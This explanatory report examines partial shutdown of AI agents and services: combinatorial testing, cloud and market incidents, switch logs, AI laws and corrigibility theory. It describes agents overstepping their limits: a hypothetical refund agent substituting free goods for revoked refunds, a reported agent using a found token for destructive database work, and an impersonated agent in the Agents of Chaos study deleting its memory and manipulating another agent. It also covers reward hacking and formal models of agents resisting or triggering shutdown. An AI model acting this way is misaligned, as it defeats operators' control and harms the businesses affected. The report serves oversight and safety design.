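Pair tests are worthwhile because most software faults have simple causes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions.

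Testing settings only in pairs still misses some faults. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows that 13 tests can cover every combination of any three of ten switches, and reports that tests of this kind found roughly 90% of the bugs in four studies. Covering every combination of any six would take at least 64 tests, because six switches can be on or off in 64 different combinations.

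These tests also cover only the conditions someone thought to list. Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 took only two conditions to trigger, a kill switch and a rule with the action "execute". A pair test would have found the fault if the engineers had included the type of rule as a setting.

The same numbers may not hold for a learned model. Kuhn and colleagues limit their argument to software whose inputs take only a few possible values and whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A language model's input is its whole context, including the prompt, the memory and everything the customer has written, and a conversation is a sequence of events. Two conversations with identical switch settings could end differently because one customer mentioned a lawyer in the third message.

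NASA's Remote Agent, an expert system that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help, was the system in these studies most like an agent. Pair tests found more than 80% of some types of planning fault, but only about half of the faults in its planning engine and interfaces.

A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so each combination needs many runs. If a combination goes wrong in 1% of conversations, testers need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Six combinations would take 1,800 conversations, and all 1,024 would take more than 300,000. AI Engineer recommends testing every combination of prompt settings that the system can select, because variants that work individually can behave unpredictably together. This is feasible only if the system can select few combinations.

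### The flag that Google turned off by mistake

On May 19, 2025, a settings change at Google Cloud accidentally disabled a feature flag. The flag controlled how one component reported the state of virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent, to other components. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025), the change spread quickly because the checks that should have made it gradual didn't run.

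The problem first affected Spot machines, which Google rents out cheaply and can take back when it needs the capacity. Without the right reports, Spot machines that had begun to shut down couldn't finish. They piled up, and in two large US regions the backlog slowed the systems that create and change all other types of machine. At the peak, a typical request there took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. At least a dozen other Google products that create machines, including databases, also slowed down or failed. Machines that were already running weren't affected.

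| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:23 | Problems begin |
| 21:08 | Monitoring alerts engineers |
| 03:29 | Engineers start to restore the old setting |
| 03:55 | The old setting is back |
| 05:05 | The incident ends |

The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes, but the rollback took only 26 minutes. Engineers started the rollback more than six hours after the alert, perhaps partly because someone investigating a database that won't start has little reason to suspect a flag about reporting. Once the rollback was done, clearing the backlog took another 70 minutes.

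### What the refund agent might do without refunds

AI services add some interactions of their own. Engineers have reported agents that acted through unintended routes and helpers that their parent's switches did not control. A fallback could also become overloaded, a control could lose its input, or a helper could wait forever. These last three dangers are inferences from how AI services work, though ordinary software has failed in similar ways.

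Suppose the shop's staff revoke the payment key. The agent still has instructions to compensate customers whose goods arrive broken, and tools that can send a free replacement, issue a discount code or reduce the price of an order to zero. When a refund fails, the model may try one of these. The shop would then stop paying refunds but could start sending out free goods. The model could do this without trying to work against anyone, because nothing in its context distinguishes a deliberate shutdown from a broken tool.

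AI Engineer repeats an account of an agent at the company Pocket OS that reportedly found an unrelated access token in another file and used it to run a destructive database operation. Nobody had switched off a tool in that case, so the case is only indirect evidence that an agent will replace a disabled tool with another. But an agent that will use a credential it finds by chance would probably also use a second tool that its operators gave it.

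Substitution is often helpful, as when an agent that can't send email offers a draft, so the shop shouldn't prevent it altogether. It could set one budget for everything of value the agent gives away, including refunds, codes and replacement goods, and enforce it outside the model. Staff could then stop all of these by setting the budget to zero. The software should also tell the agent that staff have suspended compensation, which makes it less likely to look for an alternative.

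Stored replies can also keep a switch from working. Some services store replies to common questions to save money. AI Engineer warns that these services can keep returning a reply written under the old prompt after an operator changes it. For example, the shop might remove a promise of instant refunds from the prompt, but customers could still receive stored replies that contain it.

The fallback can fail if it receives too much work at once. Suppose an AI company withdraws a model that handles 6,000 requests a minute and diverts them to an older model, which can handle 3,000 and already receives 2,000. The older model now receives 8,000 requests a minute, so 5,000 have to wait or fail. If customers' programs resend all 5,000 a minute later, 13,000 requests arrive in the second minute. Customers who already used the older model lose service too. The company would do better to divert only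 the 1,000 requests a minute that the older model has room for, choose which customers get that capacity, and tell the others when to try again.

People can be overloaded in the same way. If the refund agent hands staff five requests a minute, and each takes two minutes to check, the shop needs ten people doing nothing else.

A fallback that can handle the load may still be less safe. As after a rollback, the older model may be vulnerable to tricks that the newer one resists, and it gets the same tools and budget when work is diverted to it. The shop can reduce this risk by limiting the agent's authority whenever it switches to the older model, so that the model prepares refunds but a person approves them.

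Switching off one safety control may disable another that depends on it. Suppose the shop has a circuit breaker that stops refunds when the safety classifier flags ten suspicious messages in an hour. When the classifier starts blocking honest customers, staff turn it off. The count of suspicious messages drops to zero, so the breaker can't trip, and the dashboard looks better than before. To avoid this, the breaker should treat a missing report as a fault, and should accept a count of zero only if the classifier is running.

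Finally, the parent agent may wait for a helper that no longer exists. If staff stop the helper that examines photographs, the parent could leave the customer without an answer indefinitely, or start a new helper every minute and spend money on each. It might also keep the order locked so that staff can't process it by hand. Google's half-finished Spot machines caused similar trouble. Zave describes a related failure in which two colleagues each use a feature that calls the other as soon as both phones are free. The features act at the same moment, block each other, and keep retrying at the same time while both phones sit idle.

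A time limit on waiting and a message telling the parent that staff stopped the helper on purpose would solve most of this. The same applies to other unfinished work that depends on the part that was switched off.

### The trading halts of August 24, 2015

Stock exchanges have used partial shutdowns during market turmoil. After the flash crash of May 2010, US markets introduced a rule that pauses trading in a single security for at least five minutes if its price moves too far too fast. On the morning of August 24, 2015, prices fell sharply and the rule paused trading 1,278 times.

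The disruption was worst in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. *Equity Market Structure in 2016 and for the Future* (White, 2016), a speech by the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains why trading halts elsewhere affect them. Normally, if a fund's price falls to $80 while its holdings are worth $100, professional traders buy the fund and profit from the difference, which pushes its price back up. To do this they need to know what the holdings are worth. If some of those shares aren't trading normally, the traders may stop trading the fund, and its price can drift far from the value of its holdings.

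Many shares did open late on the New York Stock Exchange that morning. Five minutes after the market opened, the exchange had started trading in only 38% of its listed companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to the summary of the SEC's research note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Ten minutes later the figure was 86%. The shares that had not yet opened there were trading on other exchanges, but without their usual main market.

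The SEC's counts don't support the simple explanation that halts in single shares caused the trouble in the funds. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts, or 83%, were in 327 exchange-traded products, and only 220 were in other securities. A large fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq share had opened on time. However, 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts.

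In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC staff paper, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest. Funds that had lost the most standing offers to buy and sell were five times more likely to pause than those that had lost the fewest. Gerig and Murphy didn't test whether halts or late openings among a fund's holdings made the fund more likely to pause. A rush to sell and a shortage of buyers probably explain much of the morning's disruption, and missing prices may have been one reason for the shortage.

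The clearest interaction that day was between two safety controls. A separate rule pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. The official index used each company's price on its main exchange. For companies that hadn't opened there yet, it used Friday's closing price, so it fell only 5.2%. A fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, and its holdings, valued at prices from all exchanges, were down 8%. The market-wide pause probably would have happened if the index had used current prices. The New York exchange opens stocks slowly on volatile days as a precaution, and this kept current prices out of the index that the market-wide pause relies on, just as turning off the classifier would remove the data that the shop's breaker relies on.

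Restarting was also a problem. The 327 affected products averaged more than three halts each, which means that many halted again after reopening. The exchanges later agreed to reopen each security through the exchange that lists it. Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan* (2017) states that this was meant to make repeated pauses less likely.

### Stopping everything at once

A full shutdown avoids most of these combinations. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, and 1,022 of them leave some parts on and others off. An agent that isn't running can't substitute one tool for another or wait for a helper. Similarly, a market-wide pause on August 24 would have stopped the funds and their holdings together, so no fund could have traded while its holdings were halted.

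But a full shutdown shifts the disturbance to people and businesses outside the system. During a market-wide pause, nobody can sell shares to pay an urgent debt. If the shop stops its agent completely, a warehouse that relies on the agent for return labels may stop accepting parcels. If the AI company stops its model, thousands of businesses may switch to a competitor within minutes and overload it, which is the fallback problem on a larger scale.

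A full shutdown also passes through mixed states, because the parts don't all stop or restart at the same time. Google's database overload in June 2025, for example, happened during a restart. The choice between partial and full shutdown therefore depends partly on whether the operator better understands the system's own parts or what others have built on it. The shop can list every tool its own agent uses, but the AI company can't list everything its customers have built on its model, so it has a reason to prefer partial controls even though they create more combinations to test.

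### Fewer switches and a fixed order

The simplest remedy is to have fewer switches. Four switches have only 16 combinations, all of which a small team can test. The shop could replace separate switches for refunds, codes and replacements with one for all compensation. Removing temporary flags on time also helps because, according to AI Engineer, flags can link systems that seem unrelated.

The shop should then record what each part needs from the others. Ten parts form only 45 pairs, so a programmer could check each pair in an afternoon and mark those that share data, money or a queue. Calder and colleagues found that many researchers on telephone systems favour this kind of quick first pass, which leaves a shorter list for careful analysis. The control panel can then enforce the recorded dependencies. If refunds depend on the classifier, the panel could block anyone from turning off the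 classifier while refunds are on, or turn off both.

For emergencies, the shop could offer its staff a few complete bundles of settings:

| Bundle | Model | Compensation | Helpers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Newest | Agent decides, within a budget | On | On |
| Ask first | Newest | Staff approve | On | On |
| Answers only | Older | Staff handle it | Off | On |
| Stopped | None | Staff handle it | Off | Off |

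Four bundles need four sets of tests, plus tests of the twelve moves from one bundle to another, since a conversation may be under way when the settings change. However, a bundle usually switches off more than the fault requires. "Answers only" would stop the helper that queries the courier even if only the photograph checker were faulty. Staff could still use single switches when they have time to think, but a tested bundle is probably safer at three in the morning.

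The order of the changes matters as well, as it does when operators shut down a chemical plant. In general, operators should turn off a part before the parts it depends on, and turn them back on in the reverse order. To repair the classifier, for example, the shop would:

1. Turn off compensation, and confirm that a test refund fails.
2. Stop the agent from starting helpers, and end those that are running.
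3. Turn off the classifier and repair it.
4. Turn the classifier back on, and check that it catches a known fraudulent message.
5. Restore helpers, then compensation, for a small share of customers first.

If staff turned off the classifier first and took 30 seconds to reach the compensation switch, a runaway agent paying 2,000 euros a minute could give away 1,000 euros unchecked. Payments would also go unchecked if staff restored compensation before the classifier. If one part is already doing serious harm, staff should stop it first, even if this leaves other parts waiting.

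## Who may use the switches, and can their use be checked?

Suppose the shop's staff turned off refunds on Tuesday and the wrong payments stopped. On Friday, a customer complains that the agent promised a refund at 14:07 and never paid it. The shop's insurer asks why two more wrong refunds went out after the shutdown, and the owner asks who ordered the shutdown. Nobody can settle the complaint or answer these questions from a dashboard that shows only "refunds: off".

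### A record of one shutdown

The shop needs an entry like this one, which the software starts when someone uses the switch and completes as more becomes known:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Refund tool, from on to off |
| Ordered by | M. Keller, shift manager, from a personal account with a security key |
| Ordered at | Tuesday, 14:05:10 |
| Evidence | Nine refunds since 13:20 to people with no matching order (list attached) |
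| Who and what it affects | All customers; agent version 41, with Monday's system prompt |
| Still running | Answering mail, tracking parcels |
| Reached the machines | 39 of 40 servers by 14:05:40, the last at 14:09:12 |
| Confirmed by | A test refund that failed on every server at 14:10 |
| In-flight work | Two refunds paid at 14:06 and 14:08, both from the last server |
| Customers told | "Our staff are handling refunds today", from 14:12 |
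| Returned | Wednesday, 10:15, for 5% of customers |
| Return allowed by | Head of payments, after staff restored Sunday's prompt and ran 200 test conversations without a wrong refund |

The entry records the time of the order and the time it reached the last machine separately. Without the later time, the two late refunds would look like a new fault. The evidence field lets a reviewer judge Keller's decision by what she knew at 14:05 rather than with Friday's hindsight.

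The name in a log entry doesn't identify who used a switch if several people share one login. Software uses switches too, so the entry should show whether a person, an automatic circuit breaker or an AI agent did. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), a study of AI agents in cars, warns that when logs are incomplete, an attacker can introduce instructions that nobody can trace, or that seem to come from someone else.

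Anyone who misuses a switch has a reason to edit the log afterwards. A common protection is to give each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every later fingerprint. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them all, so the shop should send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outsider, such as its cloud company. Ansari reviews proposals for cloud companies to serve as record-keepers and verifiers in AI regulation, but warns that monitoring individual queries threatens users' privacy more than monitoring training does. The shop could keep its switch entries for years and delete customers' messages much sooner.

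### What each kind of shutdown leaves behind

Anyone can check a full shutdown by sending a request and getting no answer. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could tell without seeing a log. But they couldn't check whether the company was still running the model internally, and they couldn't read the government's reasons because its order is unpublished.

A partial shutdown is much harder to see from outside. A customer whose refund fails can't tell whether staff turned off refunds for everyone, blocked that one account, or made a programming mistake. Another customer who writes in at the same time may get a refund. Reproducing either result would require the model version, system prompt, memory, classifier and switch settings at each turn of the conversation. Even that might not be enough, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The software should therefore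 save each reply with the number of the configuration that produced it.

However, a well-logged partial change is better evidence of what caused a fault. Suppose staff restore Sunday's prompt at 14:30 and leave everything else on. If wrong refunds stop within minutes while honest ones continue, Monday's prompt was probably at fault. A full shutdown would have stopped both kinds, so staff could not have told whether the prompt was the cause. The fraudster might have happened to give up at 14:30, but staff could largely rule that out by restoring the prompt for only half of the customers at first. An abrupt full shutdown may also destroy evidence. Perez notes that cutting the power can corrupt the logs.

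### Silent restriction

The same controls let an AI company give someone worse service without telling them. It could slow a rival's account, send a journalist's questions to a weaker model, or block a topic in one country to please the government there. Staff could make any of these changes in seconds and reverse it before anyone investigated.

A customer singled out for a weaker model would have trouble proving it. Suppose the normal model solves 80% of the customer's test problems and the weaker one 70%. To tell them apart by the usual statistical standards, the customer would have to run about 290 problems on the suspect account and another 290 on an account known to get the normal model. A person who asks ten questions a day would probably think only that the model was working less well than usual that week. A canary release can produce the same difference between two accounts, so even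 a clear result wouldn't prove that the company had singled anyone out.

Companies have a legitimate reason to hide their detection rules, because a fraudster who learns exactly which message triggered a block can rewrite it and try again. That reason rarely justifies hiding the restriction itself for long. When Anthropic notifies users about diverted Fable 5 requests, for example, it needn't reveal how the classifier works. If a company needs to restrict an account silently while it investigates, it could make the restriction expire after three days unless a second person renews it, and show the full record to an independent reviewer.

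Companies can also keep rollbacks secret. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back some of the training of its Mythos Preview model in February after finding reward hacking, which means earning high scores in unintended ways. It also disclosed that it had frozen some of its training environments in April. It had announced neither step at the time. Both steps seem prudent, and they delayed development rather than restricting customers, but outsiders learned of them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

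### Who holds which switch

Perez lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different organisations usually control them:

| Party | What it can stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, as deployer | The agent's program and its access to tools | The same model, for every other business |
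| The AI company, as developer | The model's answers | The shop's program, with tool calls already under way |
| A cloud provider | The servers that the shop or the AI company rents | A copy of the program that someone starts elsewhere |
| A government | Usually nothing directly, though it may order a company to act | Whatever the order or the company's controls don't cover |

Stopping an AI agent effectively may require several of the firms behind it to cooperate, and Perez found no rule that obliges them to do so. The effort to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, depended on volunteers from antivirus firms, internet registries and other companies. One participant said later that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit.

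Within one organisation, who may use a switch should depend on whether wrongly turning a component off is worse than wrongly leaving it on. The shop could let any employee turn off refunds, since a needless shutdown only makes customers wait, but require a manager to turn them back on. It should require two people to turn off the safety classifier but only one to restore it. An escalator's stop button is permissive like the refund switch, since anyone present may press it, but Perez points out that an unjustified stop can injure the riders.

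### The stranger who called himself Chris

Widely shared authority makes impersonation easier. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes an agent named Ash that took part in group conversations on Discord, a chat service, where its owner used the display name "Chris". A researcher acting as a stranger repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information until it stopped cooperating and referred such requests to its owner. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent user ID hadn't changed, and refused.

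The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its suspicions. Ash judged the request by the name and tone, and accepted the researcher as its owner. The researcher then got Ash to delete the files holding its memory and settings, change its name, and hand over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues also report that Ash complied with an order to shut down the system, although their screenshot's caption describes Ash only as beginning to prepare the shutdown.

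This is a single case, and several researchers had failed at the same impersonation before one succeeded. In other tests, Ash correctly dismissed more than 14 variations of fake system commands and tags claiming special authority. But a switch must reject strangers every time, and Ash's decision depended on which channel it was in.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a stable ID. A digital signature is a more general solution, and it would have stopped the false Chris. The owner signs each command with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes an identity system for agents, works through two attacks. In one, the attacker copies another agent's identifier but can't produce a valid signature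 without that agent's secret key. In the other, the attacker signs with its own valid key while claiming to be someone else, and checking the public register reveals the attacker's real identity.

A signature proves that someone used the key, but not that the key's owner still has it or that the signer is allowed to turn off that tool. An attacker could also record a genuine "turn refunds on" command and resend it a week later, so each command should carry a timestamp and a number that the software accepts only once.

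Like other controls, these checks should run outside the agent. Perez argues that an agent should not get to decide whether a valid command binds it. In the shop, the program that holds the payment key should verify the manager's signature and stop the payments without input from the model. This would also protect against agents that try to stop each other. In another of Shapira and colleagues' experiments, a researcher planted instructions in a shared document that Ash had agreed to follow, and Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down.

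### What the EU's AI Act requires

Four articles of the AI Act are directly relevant to switches and their records. They apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants would be. The "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market, and the "deployer" is the one that uses it.

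| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs relevant events automatically |
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Let the people overseeing the system interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that may break the rules, and inform its deployers |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend use if the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, and tell the provider and the authorities |

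None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates.

When the duties do apply, they will leave gaps. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Presumably these should include any use of a stop button, but the article doesn't specify this or require a record of who pressed it. Perez notes that the Act sets out the order in which companies must notify each other but doesn't require anyone to confirm that a system has stopped. The deployer also has to judge the risk with little information of its own, since the provider writes the instructions and the deployer can't inspect the model.

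No public authority can use the stop button under Article 14. A national authority that finds a system dangerous must first give the company up to 15 working days to act. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the refund agent, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

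### American laws and the AI Kill Switch Act

California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 was the first serious American attempt to require a shutdown switch. By Perez's account, it would have required developers of the largest models to be able to stop the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance when they would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

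California's later law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 and requires disclosure instead of a switch. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. But Perez notes that the law gives nobody the power to interrupt the model after such a report. New York's similar law has the same gap.

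The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on July 23, 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a system after an incident. These incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises as a risky action by the model that its developer didn't intend.

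Congressman Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers partial shutdown more fully than any of the laws. It would direct the department to consider requiring graduated "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. These range from slowing the model's output or limiting user access, to disabling one capability, to suspending or shutting down the whole technology. Another option is to move a dependent operation to a backup or an earlier version, which is close to a rollback.

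Perez adds that companies would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data when they received an order, which would help a later investigator. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for turning the system back on.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems whose training cost more than $100 million in computing. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill would apply only if the company had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Days before the bill, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it began in a test of an unreleased model,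 and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company doesn't offer to others.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will be in the leadership of a Democratic House.

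### Seven binding rules out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's AI law, and a California law on labelling AI-generated content.

The count depends on what one includes. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots with much the same contents, and treating them as one would make the count seven out of 28. Nine others are technical standards or company commitments, which nobody would expect to bind like a law. Perez also excludes powers to cut off a single user, although these are partial shutdowns too.

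The seven vary widely. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the company must comply unless it has good cause. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a shutdown that the company has no means to carry out. In Vietnam, developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require them to do so. The narrower California law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters the licensed system so that it can no longer label its output.

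A Chinese measure on humanlike chatbots, in force since July 2026, comes closest to requiring an auditable partial shutdown. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop it, and keep the relevant records. None of the forty specifies who may allow a stopped system to return to service, or on what evidence, so the last row of the shop's log entry goes beyond all of them.

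Some voluntary standards are more detailed about engineering. Manage 2.4 of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems. In its 2022 Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft asks its developers to describe the system's rollback plan, its support for turning features off, and how long each takes to reach every endpoint. Cloudflare's and Google's engineers needed that last figure during their outages. But as Perez observes, Microsoft only asks developers to describe these abilities and doesn't require them to build any.

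### What the leading developers promise

The companies that build the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if they find them. Perez read Anthropic's framework from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025, and found that none provides for halting a model that is already running. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances. Google DeepMind would withhold a model whose risks were unacceptable, but it makes that judgement before release. OpenAI would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

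The emphasis on decisions before release isn't new. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight had conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and seven for halting plans to develop one.

In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. According to Perez, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but continued developing it. This was in effect a partial shutdown inside the company, though the framework provides only for halting development.

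Without these promises, a customer or regulator has no published standard to hold a company to, such as a maximum time for a stop to reach every server. A company may still have switches, as Anthropic showed when it took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order.

Outside inspectors may soon be able to check more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside the leading laboratories, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, though only by contract. If the evaluators could also read the switch logs, they could compare the restrictions a company announced with the ones it used.

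## Is a system that can be partly shut down corrigible?

When the shop revokes the payment key, the refund agent can no longer pay people, regardless of the model's goals. The shop therefore controls the agent in one respect. A corrigible agent would also not try to get the key back, even if it could, and would accept changes to its goals as well as to its tools.

Researchers have mostly studied corrigibility through mathematical models of an agent with a single off button. These models help explain why an agent might resist being shut down, but few include an operator who removes one tool and leaves the rest of the system running.

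### Why indifference fails

Soares and colleagues turned their broad definition of corrigibility into five conditions for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It makes sure that any helpers or successors it creates obey the button too.
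5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The agent in the model chooses the action with the highest expected utility, a number for how well an outcome satisfies its goal. The obvious design gives it one goal while the shutdown button is unpressed and another, shutting down, once someone presses it. The agent must expect equal utility from both, or it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 100 to the agent and shutting down is worth 20, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 200, it gains by alarming people until they press it.

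Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. This threat gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong's idea was to make the AI indifferent instead. Soares and colleagues tested a version that adds a correction, f, to the utility of shutting down:

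f = expected utility of normal work if nobody presses the button − expected utility of shutting down if somebody does

With the values 100 and 20, f is 80. The agent expects 100 whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any value to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down if someone presses the button, because f stays the same whatever the agent does afterwards.

This design fails the condition about helpers. If the agent can build a helper that obeys the button, or save a minute by building one that ignores it, it will build the one that ignores it. That helper makes shutdown worse, but f rises by the same amount to compensate. Armstrong's own version avoids this fault, though the agent still behaves as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

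The design also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The correction makes the agent value every plan by what happens when the button stays unpressed. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead plan to do something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it.

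The same mathematics can describe some partial shutdowns. The forum post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* treats the button more generally, as something that switches the agent from one goal to another. The second goal could be "answer the mail but pay no refunds". But the agent would have the same faults. It wouldn't spend even a minute making sure that its helpers also stopped paying refunds. Each combination of switches might also need its own goal and correction.

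### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

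Suppose the refund agent plans to send customers their delivery updates and pay a list of overdue refunds. Say the updates are worth 5 to the shop, and the refunds are worth 3 if the list is honest and −10 if a fraudster has added names to it. The agent thinks the two cases are equally likely.

| Agent's move | Honest list | Fraudulent list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the whole plan at once | 8 | −5 | 1.5 |
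| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the plan and wait | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the human knows whether the list is honest and stops the plan if it isn't. Waiting is then worth 2.5 more to the agent than its next best move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent treats the human's decision as information about what the human wants.

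The result depends on the agent's doubt and the human's judgement. An agent that is certain the list is honest expects to gain nothing by asking, and to lose if the human might refuse by mistake. Even the uncertain agent should stop deferring if the human makes the wrong decision more than about 38% of the time. Sometimes that would be sensible. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent that wrongly considers its overseers incompetent would stop deferring for the same reason.

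The agent also has less incentive to leave the switch working if it can learn about the list elsewhere. It may disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this by making the agent extremely unsure of everything, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the agent has more actions to choose from.

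For doubt to make an agent accept correction, it also has to cover the actual mistake in the agent's goal. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### A switch for half of the plan

In the off-switch game, the human can only accept or reject the whole action. Suppose the shop's manager can also disable the refunds and let the agent send the updates. Continuing the illustration:

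| What the manager can do | Honest list | Fraudulent list | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | −5 | 1.5 |
| Stop the whole plan | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Disable only the refunds | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |

The partial switch is worth 2.5 more to the shop than the full one because it preserves the updates when the list is fraudulent. If the agent can otherwise only run everything or switch itself off, its gain from deferring doubles from 2.5 to 5.

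A cautious agent could also drop the refunds and send only the updates, which is worth 5. It would still gain 1.5 by deferring to a manager who has a partial switch. But if the manager has only a full switch, submitting the whole plan is worth 4, so the agent does better by sending the updates and never asking about the refunds. A partial switch can therefore give an agent a reason to consult people that a full switch doesn't.

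The benefit of a partial switch depends on the manager being able to tell which part is bad. If she makes the wrong decision about the refunds with probability e, deferring is worth 6.5 × (1 − e), which falls below 5 once e exceeds about 23%. The two parts also have to be separable. If the updates tell customers that their refunds are on the way, sending the updates alone might be worth −2. The manager should then stop the whole plan when the list is fraudulent, so the partial switch adds nothing.

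Most importantly, the agent has to share the shop's goals. An agent that valued paying refunds for its own sake would lose something whenever the manager disabled refunds, and it would have no reason to ask under either table.

### Useful agents and the shutdown button

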